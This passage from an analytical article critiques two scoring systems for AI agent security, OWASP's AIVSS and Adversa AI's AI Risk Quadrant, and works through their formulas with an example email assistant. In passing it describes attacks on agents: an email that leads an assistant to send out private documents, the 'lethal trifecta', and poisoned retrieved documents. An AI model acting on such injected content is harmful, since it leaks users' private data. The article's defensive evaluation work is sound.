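*T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. *M* is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

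AIVSS therefore scores a vulnerability in an agent, not the agent itself. OWASP also tells users not to average the scores of several findings, as a company might do to get one figure for the email assistant. The scale is ordinal, so a 6 is worse than a 5, but the gap between them need not equal the gap between 9 and 10.

OWASP scores ten examples with both CVSS and AIVSS. The CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, from low to critical. The AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with three rated high and seven critical. The lowest-scoring example is an assistant that an attacker gradually steers into giving inaccurate answers. Its score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 under AIVSS, even though it has no relevant tools.

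This compression comes from the formula. If a flaw has a working demonstration and no mitigation, it scores at least 7.76 in an agent with *F* = 8, so even a trivial flaw counts as high. With *F* = 10, every such flaw counts as critical. OWASP says the adjustment can significantly reorder findings, but only one pair changes places in its ten examples.

The mitigation factor, by contrast, lowers scores. Strong mitigation multiplies a score by 0.67, so no finding can score above 6.7, which is medium. The choice between "weak" and "strong" mitigation can therefore matter more than the ten factors together. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed on while they wait for data from real deployments.

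### How the AI Risk Quadrant works

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) does score whole agents. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) applied it to 100 agents in June. The publisher, Adversa AI, sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits if buyers conclude that agents need testing. AIRQ is not fully independent of AIVSS, because Polyakov is also a founding member of the AIVSS project.

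Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes the method, which scores each agent in its documented default configuration. Attack surface (*A*) has ten weighted factors. Blast radius (*B*), the damage a compromised agent could do, has six. The next table applies both to the email assistant, first as described and then with an added tool that runs shell commands under the user's account. The ratings, from 0 to 4, are illustrative.

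| Dimension | Factor | Weight | Email assistant | With shell tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | User input | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| *A* | External data | 14% | 4 | 4 |
| *A* | Memory | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| *A* | Reasoning | 8% | 2 | 2 |
| *A* | Planning | 8% | 2 | 2 |
| *A* | Tool execution | 15% | 2 | 4 |
| *A* | Orchestration | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| *A* | Other agents | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| *A* | Output processing | 7% | 3 | 3 |
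| *A* | Configuration | 8% | 3 | 3 |
| *B* | Code execution | 20% | 0 | 3 |
| *B* | File access | 15% | 1 | 3 |
| *B* | Network access | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| *B* | Credentials | 15% | 2 | 3 |
| *B* | Autonomous action | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| *B* | Deployment access | 15% | 0 | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. The rater adds a penalty to each attack surface factor for published evidence about that particular agent: 0.5 for an attack described in theory, 1 for a demonstration, 1.5 for a moderate CVE, and 2 for a severe CVE, a real incident or a zero-click attack. No factor can exceed 5.
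2. *A* is the weighted average of the adjusted factors, rescaled so that the maximum is 10. If the agent has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta (untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out), *A* is at least 4.8.
3. *B* is the weighted average of the six damage factors, also rescaled to a maximum of 10. Neither *A* nor *B* can fall below 1.
4. Defence (*D*) is the sum of five ratings from 0 to 3, for input filtering, isolation, control of actions, output filtering and monitoring. The maximum is 15.

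The final score is

AIRQ = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

Adversa AI labels scores of 6 or more "minimal risk", 5 to 6 "low", 4 to 5 "medium", 3 to 4 "high" and below 3 "critical". A separate chart places agents in four quadrants, with boundaries at *A* = 5 and *D* = 7. Of the 100 agents, 40% are "Exposed Giants" (large attack surface, weak defences), 33% are "Tight Operators" (small surface, strong defences), 16% are "Humble Providers" (small surface, weak defences) and 11% are "Fortified Leaders" (large surface, strong defences).

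### Testing the formula

When *D* = 7, the fraction equals 1, so the score is *B* regardless of the attack surface. A larger attack surface lowers the score when *D* is below 7 and raises it when *D* is above 7. For an agent with *B* = 5 and *D* = 14, increasing *A* from 2 to 8 raises the score from 6.43 to 8.08.

The score also rises with *B*, whatever the defences. For an agent with *A* = 5 and no defences, increasing *B* from 2 to 8 raises the score from 1.0 to 4.0. Its label improves from "critical" to "medium" even though the agent can do far more damage.

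Adversa AI says the score expresses "AI Risk Appetite", meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when the defences match the exposure. A higher score is supposed to identify a powerful, well-protected agent. This explains the first result, because an agent that reads many sources safely is more useful than one that reads few. It does not justify the second result, because the formula penalises only unprotected exposure, although Adversa AI says it penalises unprotected capability. Labelling the bands as risk levels adds to the confusion.

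Adding the shell tool improves the email assistant's score, even though it moves the assistant to a worse quadrant of the chart, from Humble Providers to Exposed Giants. Without the tool, *A* is 4.74, which the floor raises to 4.8, and *B* is 3.75. If each defence rates 1, *D* is 5 and the score is 3.23, or "high risk". The tool raises *A* to 5.34 and *B* to 6.38, which raises the score to 5.44, or "low risk". Even if the tool ran without any isolation, reducing *D* to 4, the score would be 4.97.

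The floor of 4.8 is also lower than it needs to be. It is just under the boundary of 5, so the original email assistant counts as having a small attack surface, even though a stranger's email could lead it to send out private documents. Adversa AI derives the boundary from the floor. It got the floor by rescaling an earlier value of 6.0, which it does not explain, when the formula changed.

A published profile has the same problem as the worked example. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* gives OpenClaw an attack surface of 8.58, a blast radius of 9.25 and a defence score of 1, for an AIRQ score of 4.24. The page labels this score "High" and also places it in the critical band, but it is medium under the published bands. An agent with the same exposure and defences but a blast radius of only 2 would score 0.92, which is critical. The three separate ratings describe OpenClaw's danger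 much better than the combined score.

### Exposure and attention

The evidence penalty mixes an agent's exposure with how much researchers have studied it. Suppose an agent rates 2 on every attack surface factor and lacks one part of the lethal trifecta, so that the floor doesn't apply. Its *A* is 4.0. If researchers then published a severe CVE for each factor, *A* would double to 8.0 without any change to the agent's design.

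In a well-defended agent, those discoveries would even improve the final score. With *B* = 5 and *D* = 14, it would rise from 7.22 to 8.08. A rater might reduce *D* if the flaws bypassed a defence, but the formula doesn't require this.

Neelou and colleagues warn that agents with more published vulnerabilities may only have had more scrutiny, and they advise buyers to treat a clean record as an open question. Their score contradicts this advice by giving a clean record no penalty.

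The penalty can also remain in the score after the flaw is patched. Four of OpenClaw's factors have the maximum value of 5, which is possible only with a penalty, and together these penalties account for at least 0.9 of its 8.58 points. All nine vulnerabilities that the profile lists as evidence have been patched. The Manadhata-Wing metric, by contrast, does not count known flaws and changes only when the software changes.

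Attention affects the defence ratings too. A control can score 3 only with publicly verifiable evidence, and 2 with detailed vendor documentation. This is a reasonable way to discourage empty claims, and Neelou and colleagues report that 83% of claimed defences have no public evidence. But a low *D* may mean that an agent has weak controls or that outsiders can't inspect them, and a buyer would respond differently to each.

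### What a score should publish

A composite score should come with its components, so that a buyer can see why an agent scored badly. It should also come with a test of how much the ranking depends on the weights, a measure of agreement between independent raters, and a comparison with attacks that happened after the rating.

| Score | Components | Sensitivity to weights | Agreement between raters | Check against later incidents |
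|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Quadrant | yes, with reasons for each agent | none | variation admitted, no figure | none |
| AIVSS 0.8 | yes in its examples, optional in users' reports | none | none | none; calibration planned |
| CVSS in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study | yes | none, though they measured how much each component varied | each model's ratings, but no overall measure | none |

Small changes to the weights can reverse a ranking, as they did for the two FTP servers. Changing the AI Risk Quadrant's threshold of 7 can do the same. Suppose two agents both have *B* = 6 and *D* = 8, but one has *A* = 9 and the other *A* = 3. The more exposed agent ranks higher, at 6.55 to 6.32. With a threshold of 9, it would rank lower, at 5.57 to 5.75. Adversa AI describes 7 as the point where more controls are present than absent, but 7 is slightly less than half of 15. Adversa AI could look for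 such reversals by scoring its agents with a second set of weights, as Dutta and Moharir did for AgentRiskBOM.

Agreement between raters matters especially when AI does the rating. An automated pipeline produces the AIRQ profiles, and people review the results it flags and approve the final list. Adversa AI says that repeated runs give extremely close base scores and that differences between raters are "bounded but real". It gives no numbers for either claim. In the CVSS study, one model changed its answer after the researchers explained what a component meant, so the final agreement was not fully independent.

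Raters could also disagree with OWASP's examples. Its rubric gives full marks for self-modification to agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. One example gives a public relations agent full marks on this factor because someone else poisoned the documents it retrieves. A stricter rater could give it 0, which would lower the agent's overall score from 8.9 to 8.4.

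Checking scores against later incidents would be the most informative test and the hardest to do. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), a scoring system for AI in general, sorts more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. It also uses simulation to show how much a score might vary, which the other systems don't do. But building a score from past incidents doesn't test whether it predicts new ones. To test that, a publisher would have to freeze its ratings, wait, and then compare attacks on high- and low-rated agents, allowing for how widely people used each one.

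### Where a coarse ranking helps

Even a rough score can help a buyer with 30 candidate agents decide which to examine first. The AI Risk Quadrant is most useful for this if the buyer looks at *A*, *B* and *D* separately instead of the combined score, and compares agents that do similar work. An agent with a high *B* and a *D* near zero deserves an early review, whatever its AIRQ score. The buyer can also use the 21 factors as a list of questions for vendors.

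Neelou and colleagues suggest first asking whether the agent runs tools and whether it runs them in a sandbox. This is sensible advice, but their main statistic for it, that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, is weaker than it looks. Code execution is itself part of the blast radius formula, and agents that can run code usually also get high ratings for files and credentials.

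A buyer also needs to rate the agent as their company will use it. Neelou and colleagues found that configurations of one platform can differ more from each other than whole classes of agents do. For example, an email assistant might send messages to anyone by default, while a company might restrict it to approved recipients.

AIVSS is useful for comparing the same flaw in two agents. With a working demonstration and no mitigation, a flaw rated 5.0 in CVSS would score 6.0 in an agent with *F* = 2 and 8.9 in one with *F* = 8, so a reviewer would deal with the second agent first. AIVSS is less useful for ranking the flaws within one agent. If they all get the same factor ratings, threat level and mitigation, they rank in the same order as in CVSS, with smaller gaps between scores. When the agent's powers account for most of the score, OWASP advises restricting its autonomy, tools or memory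 instead of relying on a patch, which is more useful guidance than the exact score.
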